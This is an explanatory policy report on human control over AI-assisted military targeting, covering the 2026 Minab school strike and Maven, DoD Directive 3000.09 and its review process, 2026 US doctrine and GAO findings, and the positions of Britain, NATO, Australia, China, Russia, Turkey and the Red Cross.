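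On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Military Times reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been inside the installation's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

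In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported that American military investigators had preliminarily concluded that the United States carried out the strike. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school's site. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a partisan account relaying Bloomberg's reporting, said the Pentagon would withhold its report until after 3 November at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December. Almost everything known about the inquiry's findings on AI therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters.

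The accounts agree most clearly that the intelligence was out of date. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which also relays Bloomberg's reporting, reports that an analyst noticed some of the changes at the site as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An official quoted by KEYT, an American television station, said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

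According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials also told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, staff took the absence of a warning as reassurance, a kind of automation bias that the West Point experiment could not test. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

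The New Arab reports that three people gave CNN a different account. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but staff ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". The two accounts could both be true if they concern different software or different staff. They call for different fixes, however, because a missing warning is a design fault, while ignoring one is a failure of discipline or command.

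It is less clear whether an AI picked out the school. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not show an AI system independently deciding to attack a school. Both can be true, because someone still has to accept a recommendation. The head of Central Command said that people kept the final authority over what to attack, and David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human made the final decision. Even if Petraeus is right, that does not show how carefully anyone checked the target. In March, former military officials had blamed people who supplied Maven with outdated data, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

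Critics have gone further than the reported findings. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. These legal criticisms do not depend on what the AI did, because an attacker has to check a target whether it comes from Maven or a paper file.

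Speed may have been the software's larger contribution. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, although staff worked in parallel and had presumably prepared many targets in advance. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff. People made those choices, but such a tempo would have been much harder to reach without the software. Even if the share of wrong targets stays at 1%, a force with time to strike 1,000 targets instead of 100 would hit ten wrong ones instead of one.

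### What might reduce over-trust

American targeting doctrine from April 2026 warns against over-reliance on AI, but reviewers learn nothing from the warning about the target in front of them. One remedy is to show them how uncertain the software is. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, so people respond to information about reliability. But that description had no bearing on whether a particular answer was right. A displayed score can mislead in the same way if engineers derived it from the wrong mix of objects.

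Some manufacturers advertise interfaces that explain their recommendations, but research cited by Kahn and colleagues indicates that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. If the recommendation concerns a building, the date of the last human check and a recent unlabelled image would probably help a reviewer more than a paragraph explaining the recommendation.

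The Cove proposes that the operator state each recommendation aloud with its confidence score, the model's identity and a flag for doubtful data, and that the commander acknowledge every item. This would stop a commander from overlooking the flag, but not from approving the strike anyway. The flag covers AI models that are newly updated, come from a partner country or have training data of unknown origin. It does not cover old information about the target, so it might not have caught the error at Minab. Software could go further and refuse any fixed target that nobody had checked within, say, 30 days. Commanders would lose some valid targets and would need a way to override the block in an emergency. Staff under pressure might then use the override routinely.

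A second reviewer helps if their judgment is independent. In the patrol example, the first reviewer rejects 80% of the false nominations and leaves about ten. If a second reviewer rejects 80% of those, two remain and the share of wrong approvals falls from 34% to about 9%. If the second reviewer sees the same labelled picture, knows that a colleague has approved it and rejects only 20% of the remaining errors, the share falls to 29%. Headquarters can encourage independence by showing the second reviewer the raw images first and hiding the software's label and the colleague's answer. A second review also adds delay and loses some targets. If each reviewer wrongly rejects one launcher in ten, the two discard nearly four of the 19. The Cove would therefore require a second authority only for riskier strikes and set a maximum delay.

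A forced delay before approval is useful if new information can arrive in the meantime. A longer wait might have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was changing. Ten more seconds with a blurred still image of a lorry would help much less. Delay is dangerous for a crew facing a real missile, but often does little harm when the target is a building. The building in Minab would still have been there after a day of checks, although the opening assault would have lost some surprise.

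Training has the best experimental support, although the West Point results cannot show that it caused the cadets' lower error rate. In *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies*, Hurley (2026), an F-15 instructor pilot, argues that operators need to understand how AI-enabled weapons work and train with them. Hurley suggests that planners could let a Collaborative Combat Aircraft supply sensor data about an unknown aircraft, but allow only people to declare the unknown aircraft hostile and clear the shot. This keeps a person responsible, but they may still depend on the machine's data for nearly everything they know.

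Reviewers also need practice at catching the software's errors, and the Patriot crew largely lacked it. Trainers could plant known errors among the nominations in an exercise and count how many the reviewers reject. This would teach reviewers what the aid's mistakes look like and give commanders an estimate of *r*, the rejection rate in the formula. A unit that catches only 12 of 60 planted errors has a rejection rate of 20%, and on the patrol aircraft's road about two-thirds of the attacks it approved would be on the wrong objects.

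## What United States policy requires and how it is checked

DoD Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, sets no minimum for *r*, the share of false nominations that reviewers reject. The Department of Defense issued the directive in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. According to Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the department updated it because technology, the department's structure and the security environment had changed, but kept its core. The directive binds every part of the department, including the combatant commands. The department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress because it is not a statute.

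### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive governs the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It covers the patrol aircraft from the earlier example because the aircraft's software finds targets for the operator. It does not cover a laser-guided missile under the aircraft's wing, because it excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand. It also excludes cyber capabilities, unguided munitions and mines. A naval mine that explodes when it senses a passing ship would otherwise look much like an autonomous weapon, because it attacks without anyone's approval.

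Another exclusion covers autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. It probably applies to a decision aid such as Maven, which recommends targets but does not launch weapons, although a wrong recommendation can also lead to a wrong attack. Just Security calls for the next version of the directive to specify how newer software should be classified. Its example is "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for using programs that plan and carry out several steps in a row and propose courses of action to commanders.

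### What counts as appropriate judgment

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the weapon's surroundings. It also depends on the time available, the weapon's function and the ways the weapon might fail.

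The directive does not require a human in the loop. The commander may exercise the required judgment instead of the operator, and the directive does not specify when anyone must do so. It also sets out how officials may approve weapons that attack without further human intervention. Only its definition of operator-supervised weapons includes the ability to override a weapon during an attack. By contrast, in its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the Pentagon promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

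The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, described a weapon that attacks without further intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 version drops the word "human", but software still cannot fill the role because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

Under the standard, the controls must show trained operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. Operators need feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have had the training to exercise appropriate judgment. Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

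In the earlier example, a drone may attack any air-defence radar transmitting inside a certain square before noon. Its commander could probably meet the standard by setting those limits carefully and understanding how the drone distinguishes one radar from another.

### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them are the same at both stages: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking military officer. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

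Before development, the officials must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the weapon will stay within the intended time and area, and that its method of selecting targets accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look for evidence that the controls and training work in practice. Someone must be monitoring the weapon's surroundings and data for changes, and tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The officials do not have to verify that a person will approve each target.

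Fielding means any operational use, even of a prototype, so a unit cannot avoid the second review by calling a combat drone an experiment. Early research does not need the first review, because formal development starts only after the preliminary design work.

Officials must review a modified weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those they approved. The Department of Defense does not specify how large a difference counts as substantial. If engineers retrain a radar-hunting drone's software every week, each change may be tiny, but after a year the drone may attack objects that the approved version ignored. It would be hard to identify which update made a new review necessary.

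### Three weapons in the review

The directive has a flow chart of four questions for deciding whether a weapon needs the senior review. A "yes" to any of them exempts the weapon. The table applies the questions to the patrol aircraft, a human-supervised automatic gun on a crewed ship, and the radar-hunting drone, assuming the drone is a new design.

| Question | Aircraft needing consent for each target | Supervised gun on a crewed ship | Drone hunting radars in an area |
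|---|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier approval cover it, or will it attack only targets that an operator selects? | Yes: exempt | No | No |
| Is it a supervised weapon that defends people's platforms or installations against sudden or massed attack, and selects only materiel targets? | – | Yes: exempt | No |
| Is it a supervised weapon that defends deployed unmanned vehicles or vessels, and selects only materiel targets? | – | – | No |
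| Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets? | – | – | No: senior review |

The aircraft loses its exemption if it also has a mode in which its makers intend it to choose targets. Even an owner who never plans to use that mode would have to remove it or apply for approval. The directive also forbids commanders in the field to modify or use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval.

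The gun is exempt from senior review only if it targets materiel, which means equipment. The exemption therefore covers a gun that selects incoming missiles but not one that selects swimmers near the hull. A crewed speedboat is harder to classify, because the boat is equipment but hitting it would kill people. A cautious reviewer would treat the crew as the likely victims and send the gun for senior review, but the text does not clearly require this.

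Moving the gun to an unmanned boat brings it under the third question, which has looser conditions. The exemption for crewed ships covers local defence against attacks that are "time-critical" or that saturate the defences. The exemption for unmanned vessels requires only that the weapon defend them. On a literal reading, a gun without senior review could therefore fire to defend an unmanned boat in situations where it could not fire to defend a crewed ship. The drafters may have assumed that the same conditions applied to both.

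The radar-hunting drone needs both reviews. It would also need them if it hunted soldiers, because the directive does not ban autonomous weapons that target people. Whether a weapon targets people or equipment matters only for the exemptions.

An exempt weapon still needs testing and a legal review, and the acquisition rules must require its programme to document why it qualifies for the exemption. The directive also lets any of the four officials involved ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause does not cover the rules on human judgment, testing or legality. It does not define urgency or set an expiry date, so a waiver could last for years in a long war.

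Outsiders do not know how often officials have used these procedures. Just Security says the natural reading is that the military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons. It notes that no report contradicts this, but that the Pentagon has never directly confirmed it. The policy's text alone does not settle the question, because it allows such weapons once the officials agree. Projects that might need their agreement reportedly include Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

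### Testing and legal review

The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, such as by using decoys or jamming. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and check that engineers can quickly reprogram the software using new data. After a weapon's first operational tests, later changes need further testing to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features.

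The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, but the directive attaches no number to this. Suppose the radar-hunting drone picks the right object in all of 30 trials. A drone that was wrong 10% of the time would still manage this about once in 24 attempts:

0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 4%.

The result therefore gives reasonable confidence only that the error rate is below about 10%. To show with the same confidence that the drone errs less than once in 1,000 attacks, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. Few programmes could afford that many trials with real aircraft, so testers must get much of the evidence from simulation. The value of that evidence depends on how closely the simulated radars and decoys resemble the enemy's.

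The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation sets standards for these tests and approves the test plans of major programmes and any others under the office's oversight. A cheap drone may fall into neither group, in which case the service that wants it can plan its tests without the director's approval. The service would still have to meet the standards, but it is less likely than an outside official to object to an unrealistic test, such as one on a range with no lorries.

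Lawyers separately check whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully. The United States never ratified Additional Protocol I, so the treaty's rule on weapons reviews does not bind it, but Pentagon directives require a legal review before a service buys or modifies a weapon. An autonomous weapon that needs senior approval gets a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding.

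A favourable review does not make every use of a weapon lawful. Lawyers might reasonably approve the radar-hunting drone for the open sea, where almost anything that transmits like an air-defence radar is one. Using the same drone over a port could be unlawful if it cannot tell the civilian radars there from air-defence radars. The commander who chooses the area still has to judge whether using the drone there is lawful.

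Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has tried to speed up these checks for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. A memo he signed on 28 September 2026 calls for lawyers to finish their review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials who see low or manageable risk in the tests are to grant interim approvals while the paperwork continues. The memo does not alter the rules for using the weapons. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a revised version on 10 November, so some of these terms may have changed.

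There is a good case for haste, since soldiers without a working defence may die during a long legal review, and ten days may be enough to review a jammer much like one already in service. But a supervised gun that shoots at drones will often qualify for the local-defence exemption from senior review. The main checks left before the gun reaches a base are then testing and the safety and legal reviews, and the memo shortens or limits some of these. If the gun's shells could fall on a town, the lawyers reviewing it may need test data that nobody can gather in ten days.

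Congress receives reports, but it does not approve individual weapons under the directive. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Committee members can use this information to question officials or withhold money. It is less useful to outsiders trying to learn whether a particular drone went through the review.

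### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to attack. The document is unclassified but has not been released. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current systems as having a "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. It envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

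These passages come from a new chapter on the future of targeting and do not authorise any weapon. The radar-hunting drone would still have to pass its senior reviews. The doctrine makes commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use, and states that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. Still, doctrine influences what forces train for and ask industry to build, so the chapter probably makes requests for autonomous weapons more likely.

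Its terms also differ from the usual ones. A human is ordinarily in the loop if the system waits for approval, regardless of who proposed the action. When Maven proposes a target and a commander approves it, the software has arguably initiated the action, even though a person has consented. "Human monitoring" could describe that arrangement or one in which the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, and the passages Bloomberg quoted are consistent with both.

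The White House's memorandum NSPM-11 followed on 5 June. It ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The new version has to match the memorandum's policy that agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adopt only AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

The White House defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A supervised gun should satisfy this. The radar-hunting drone might also satisfy it if its owners could fix the software after a mistaken attack, because the definition does not require the correction to come before impact. The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force, but it does not tell the Pentagon to abandon that standard either, so the update could leave the 2023 wording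 largely intact. Senator Gallego's June letter also asked what safeguards would apply if a revision cut testing short.

A search on 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no updated directive and no report that the Pentagon had issued one, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without releasing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so the public may never see some of the guidance.

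On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for the whole military. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that a four-star officer will lead it. Kommersant's *Хегсет объявил о создании командования по развитию автономного оружия*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that it should be fully working in October 2027.

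The 2023 directive applies to every organisation in the department, so weapons from the new command would need the same approvals as any others, and its commander would not be among the officials who grant them. But a four-star officer responsible for supplying autonomous weapons will have the motive and the rank to press for quick decisions, and might also press for broader exemptions in the next directive.

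### "Always in the loop"

When Bloomberg asked about the new doctrine, a Pentagon official said the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, according to the statement NDTV reproduces.

If each decision to fire is a critical operational decision, the first claim goes far beyond what the directive requires. It is also hard to reconcile with automatic guns such as the Phalanx, which American warships have carried since 1980. These guns can fire at an incoming missile without anyone approving the shot. The official could answer that the critical decision was to switch the gun on, but by that standard the radar-hunting drone also has a human in the loop.

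The second claim is more specific and may be accurate, because a gun that follows simple rules about speed and direction need not contain anything the Pentagon calls AI. But the official was describing the department's current practice. No public American policy obliges the department to continue it, and the department envisages in its own doctrine that it may stop. The Pentagon could make the statement binding by adding a sentence to the directive that bars any weapon from firing at a target no person has approved, with listed exceptions for defensive guns.

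### What the auditors found

The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles and its 2022 plan for "Responsible AI". On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how far the Pentagon had carried out that plan. The plan contains 64 "lines of effort", tasks such as creating tools and procedures for applying the principles, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. By April 2026, 29 of them were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Senior officials who approve an AI weapon must therefore check it against a plan that the Pentagon has only partly carried out, although some of the unfinished tasks may have little to do with weapons.

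GAO also surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects, one for each official. The projects included software that identifies targets automatically. An NPR report, carried in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, gives the main answers:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements did not align with the department's six tenets of Responsible AI.
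- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

Finding risks is partly good news, because a team that looks for problems can fix them. The answers on monitoring are more troubling. Autonomous weapons that go through the senior review need a monitoring system before fielding, because a change in the enemy's vehicles or camouflage can make tested software unreliable. Without monitoring, the users of an automatic target recogniser may learn that it has become unreliable only after a mistaken attack.

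The survey covered ten projects, fewer than 3% of the 378 AI uses that officials counted in the department in February 2026, and GAO did not choose them at random. Most of the ten had taken at least first steps towards the tenets, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not a department instruction, so a project that departs from them does not necessarily break a rule. GAO's findings concern the management of AI more than control over the use of force, and GAO did not examine whether a person consents to each weapon release.

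The office responsible for helping projects apply the tenets had filled only three of the ten posts in its Responsible AI Division by February 2026, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council where different parts of the department discuss problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times reports that officials from four parts of the department had difficulties during this gap that more collaboration could have eased. When the council resumed, it still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

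GAO recommended that the department write the charter and address the staff shortage. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the department agreed with both recommendations. KJZZ adds that the department had acted on neither by 22 October, though eight days is too short to show bad faith. Hegseth's stated priorities are less encouraging. He said in a January speech that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations, including one to specify which organisations handle particular AI tasks.

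### Should the standard stay flexible?

Human Rights Watch has campaigned since 2012 for a treaty requiring meaningful human control over the use of force. It argues that software cannot make the judgments that the law of war requires, especially about proportionality, and that nobody may be accountable when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully. On this view, the American standard is too weak because the last human judgment can come before anyone knows who will be in danger.

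The vagueness of "appropriate" makes the problem worse. Suppose officials approved a drone that could search a whole province for missile launchers for a week. The drone would have to stay within the time and area its commander intended, but those could be a week and the whole province. The officials would have to consider the risk to civilians, and the lawyers might object, but critics could not point to any particular limit on human involvement that the drone had broken.

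Defenders of the standard reply that the right amount of human involvement varies. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office was then working on the revision, told Breaking Defense in May 2022 that the original directive had "laid out a very responsible approach". A ship's crew with five seconds to stop a missile cannot approve each shot, whereas officers planning to attack a building may have days to check the target. If a rule required consent in both cases, the ship would lose its defence or its operators would learn to approve shots without checking them. Consent also did not prevent the loss of the Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot crew approved the shot.

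This is a strong argument against one rule for every weapon, but it is weaker against specific rules for different kinds of weapon, some of which the directive already has. Its exemption for a gun on a crewed ship specifies the purpose, the type of target and the need for a supervisor, and these conditions do not stop the gun from working. The Pentagon could write similar limits for offensive weapons, such as a ban on selecting people as targets without an operator's consent, or a maximum time between the last human check and the strike.

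The Pentagon has good reason to keep exact time and distance limits secret, because an enemy who knew them could exploit them, for example by hiding until a drone's permitted time ran out. But that risk is a much weaker reason to leave open whether a drone may choose a person to kill, because an enemy would gain little from knowing the answer. An enemy would also learn little if the Pentagon published how many autonomous weapons it approved each year and how many received waivers.

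## What other governments require, and the talks in Geneva

Few other governments have published rules as detailed as the American directive. Most have stated their positions in short policy documents or in speeches at the United Nations, and these seldom specify which decision a person must make. The table compares these positions. All the states listed must also obey the law of armed conflict, but that law has no rule on when a person must approve a shot.

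| Government or body | Who must decide | At which point | Is a stop function required? | Does the rule bind in law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | People, through "context-appropriate" involvement | Any stage, including when someone sets the weapon's limits | Not always, since live supervision is only one option | No, it is ministry policy |
| NATO | Not specified, but a person must be responsible | Not specified | Yes, in general terms: users must be able to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system | No, it is a political commitment |
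| Australia | The commander | Not specified for AI recommendations | Not among the policy's three main requirements | No, it is ministry policy |
| China | People, who must keep the weapon under control | Throughout its use | Yes, people must be able to suspend it at any time | No, it is a diplomatic proposal |
| Russia | Each state chooses | Each state chooses | Each state chooses | No |
| Israel | No general public rule | – | – | – |
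| Turkey | A person who authorises the mission's limits | Before the autonomous functions begin | None stated | No |

The treaty obligation closest to a human-in-the-loop requirement is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a state to check whether it could lawfully use a new weapon. It binds Britain, Australia, China and Russia, but not Israel or Turkey, which never joined the protocol. A state may reject a drone after this review because it cannot tell tanks from buses, but the review does not oblige anyone to approve the drone's targets. Ukraine is also a party to the protocol and does not appear to have published a general rule on who must choose a target.

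### Britain's flexible standard

The British Ministry of Defence set out its standard in a 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to Parliament, Watts quotes the ministry's promise to oppose systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". Under the statement, this involvement can mean supervising the weapon live or setting its limits beforehand. The drone that hunts radars inside a square until noon could therefore meet the British standard, as it could the American one, if its commander chose the limits carefully.

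The British Ministry of Defence turned its AI principles into staff instructions in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), which covers all AI, not only weapons. Each main branch of the ministry must appoint a senior officer to answer for its use of AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. According to The Cove, the November 2024 version calls for "appropriate human oversight". JSP 936 is an internal rule rather than a statute, so the ministry can change it without a vote in Parliament.

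Britain used to define autonomy so narrowly that almost no weapon qualified. A doctrine document that the ministry has since withdrawn reserved the term "fully autonomous" for machines that could understand "higher-level intent" and choose a course of action without human oversight. Under that definition, the radar-hunting drone would not be fully autonomous, because it only matches signals to a list. Watts criticised the definition as one that technology might never meet, and recommended that Britain adopt the American one.

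What a government's assurances rule out depends on how it defines autonomy. In its air-power doctrine of November 2022, the ministry stated that Britain had no armed autonomous aircraft and "no intention of developing them". Watts asked for clarification because the British military had ordered the Switchblade 300, a small loitering munition. Its operators must approve each strike, but officials at the manufacturer had said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission more or less existed. The ministry's statement was easy to defend if "autonomous" meant able to understand intent, but harder if it meant only able to find and attack a target without human help.

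### The British debate of 2026

In June 2026 Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that British defence officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets. One official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The Ministry of Defence does not appear to have announced a decision by early December, and the British delegation did not mention any change when it spoke at the UN in September.

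The reported requirement is stricter than the ministry's published policy. If commanders can provide the necessary human involvement by setting limits, software is already allowed to choose individual targets. Phalanx guns on British warships have worked that way for decades. Officials may have been discussing an unpublished rule, or an expectation that has developed around offensive weapons. In either case, dropping it could change what British forces do without any change to the 2022 statement.

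The official's argument is partly persuasive when an enemy uses jamming, because a drone that must wait for an operator's answer may never receive it. But Britain still has its own duties towards civilians even if an enemy ignores the law. The argument supports letting a drone finish an attack on a tank that an operator has already chosen, and perhaps letting it choose among warships at sea. It is a much weaker justification for letting a drone choose targets in a town, where the extra mistakes would mostly harm people who have no part in the enemy's decisions.

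### NATO and Australia

NATO's principles for military AI, agreed in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and say that "clear human responsibility shall apply". A commander can satisfy the second part by accepting responsibility for whatever a weapon does, which helps an investigator afterwards but does not ensure that anyone looked at the target. Semafor reports that other NATO countries are also debating whether to relax such constraints.

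Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 requires uses of AI to be lawful, follow the department's values and have controls in proportion to the risk. The Cove points out that the policy does not yet define a standard for a commander who receives a target recommendation from AI. In its ninety-second scenario, a commander relying on an ally's software has to ask a legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" Under Australian law, Australia's standard applies, but the ally's engineers designed the software around their own procedures.

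The Cove proposes five questions for the legal officer. Two are particularly useful in a coalition: whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, and whether Australia's own rules of engagement permit the strike. The legal officer in its scenario has only thirty seconds to advise, or six seconds per question, so staff would have to answer most of the questions before the recommendation reached the commander, for example by checking the ally's software and its data before the operation.

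### China's test for unacceptable weapons

China has proposed a ban on what it calls unacceptable autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five characteristics of such a weapon:

1. It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
2. No person intervenes or has control at any time while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and injures regardless of the conditions, the surroundings or the target.
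5. It learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The usual reading is that a weapon must meet all five conditions, which almost no weapon does. The radar-hunting drone is lethal and may operate without human intervention, but it fails the third condition if it has a radio receiver that accepts an abort order. Even without a receiver, it fails the fourth because it attacks only radars, and it fails the fifth if its software does not change in use. Few armies would want a weapon that met the fourth condition, since it would attack their own troops too. A ban on these terms would therefore require China, or anyone else, to give up very little.

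China's description of an acceptable weapon is much stricter. People must be able to suspend the weapon at any time, and its use must comply with the law of armed conflict. Read literally, the first condition excludes any drone that flies out of radio range or into jamming. Many weapons would be neither acceptable nor unacceptable under these descriptions, and the proposal leaves their status open. A drone might stay off the unacceptable list because its abort control works on a test range, even if enemy jamming would disable that control during an attack.

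### Russia and Turkey

Russia would let each government choose its own form of human control. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate called human control an important part of obeying the law, but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Under this approach, a government could count the order to launch as sufficient control, and other states would have no agreed standard for disputing it.

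Turkey agrees that a person should authorise the limits of a mission, but not that anyone must then supervise it continuously. On 4 September, hours before experts in Geneva adopted a text on autonomous weapons, Turkey's delegate recorded several reservations. According to a United Nations transcript, the delegate said the text did not require "constant direct human control" and did not rule out autonomous functions, "including for self-protection and navigation", within limits that a person had already authorised.

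Self-protection is the more important of these two examples. An armed aircraft protects itself when it turns away from an incoming missile, but arguably also when it shoots down the fighter that fired the missile. If an operator's approval of the mission covers both, the aircraft could attack a crewed fighter that no person had selected. The Turkish statement does not make clear whether self-protection includes such attacks.

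### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty clause on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 while criticising its own government's policy. It argued that nearly everyone would object to a weapon that used force with no human control. It also pointed out that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, has no useful control either, and the word "meaningful" excludes that case.

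Article 36 later set out what such control requires. The technology must be predictable and reliable, and its users must have accurate information about the weapon, the intended result and the surroundings. Someone must be able to make a judgment and intervene in time, and someone must be accountable. A system in which one operator approves the actions of five drones without time to study the images would not meet these requirements, even though a human is in the loop.

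In September 2025 forty-two states, not including Australia, called for meaningful human control in a joint statement to the Geneva talks. The Cove treats the American, British and NATO standards as similar to one another, and regards meaningful human control as a more substantive proposal that would affect what forces buy and how they train. Critics reply that "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", which is true of the words themselves, but the standards differ more clearly in what the control applies to. Article 36 asked for control over individual attacks, while the American standard concerns the use of force in general.

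The main military objection is that armed forces work by command, not by continuous control. A commander who sends a platoon to take a village does not aim each rifle, and an artillery officer cannot call back a shell, yet the law holds both responsible for their orders. According to Watts, American diplomats have similarly argued that autonomy can help carry out a commander's intent. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that during the 2025 talks the chair asked delegates whether people must exercise control when the weapon selects and engages a target, or could do so indirectly beforehand.

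This is a good objection to a rule that somebody must steer or watch every weapon until impact, but a weaker defence of long autonomous searches. The soldiers in the platoon have legal duties of their own and can hold fire if they see children in a doorway. The shell has no judgment, but it lands within a minute or so, roughly where the officer aimed it. A drone that searches for an hour has much of the platoon's freedom to choose targets but no more moral judgment than the shell. The commander can make up for that only by deciding close enough to the attack, in time and place, to take account of who is there.

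### What the Red Cross would prohibit

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed specific rules to address this concern. It recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. For all others, it recommends limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks, with human supervisors who can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

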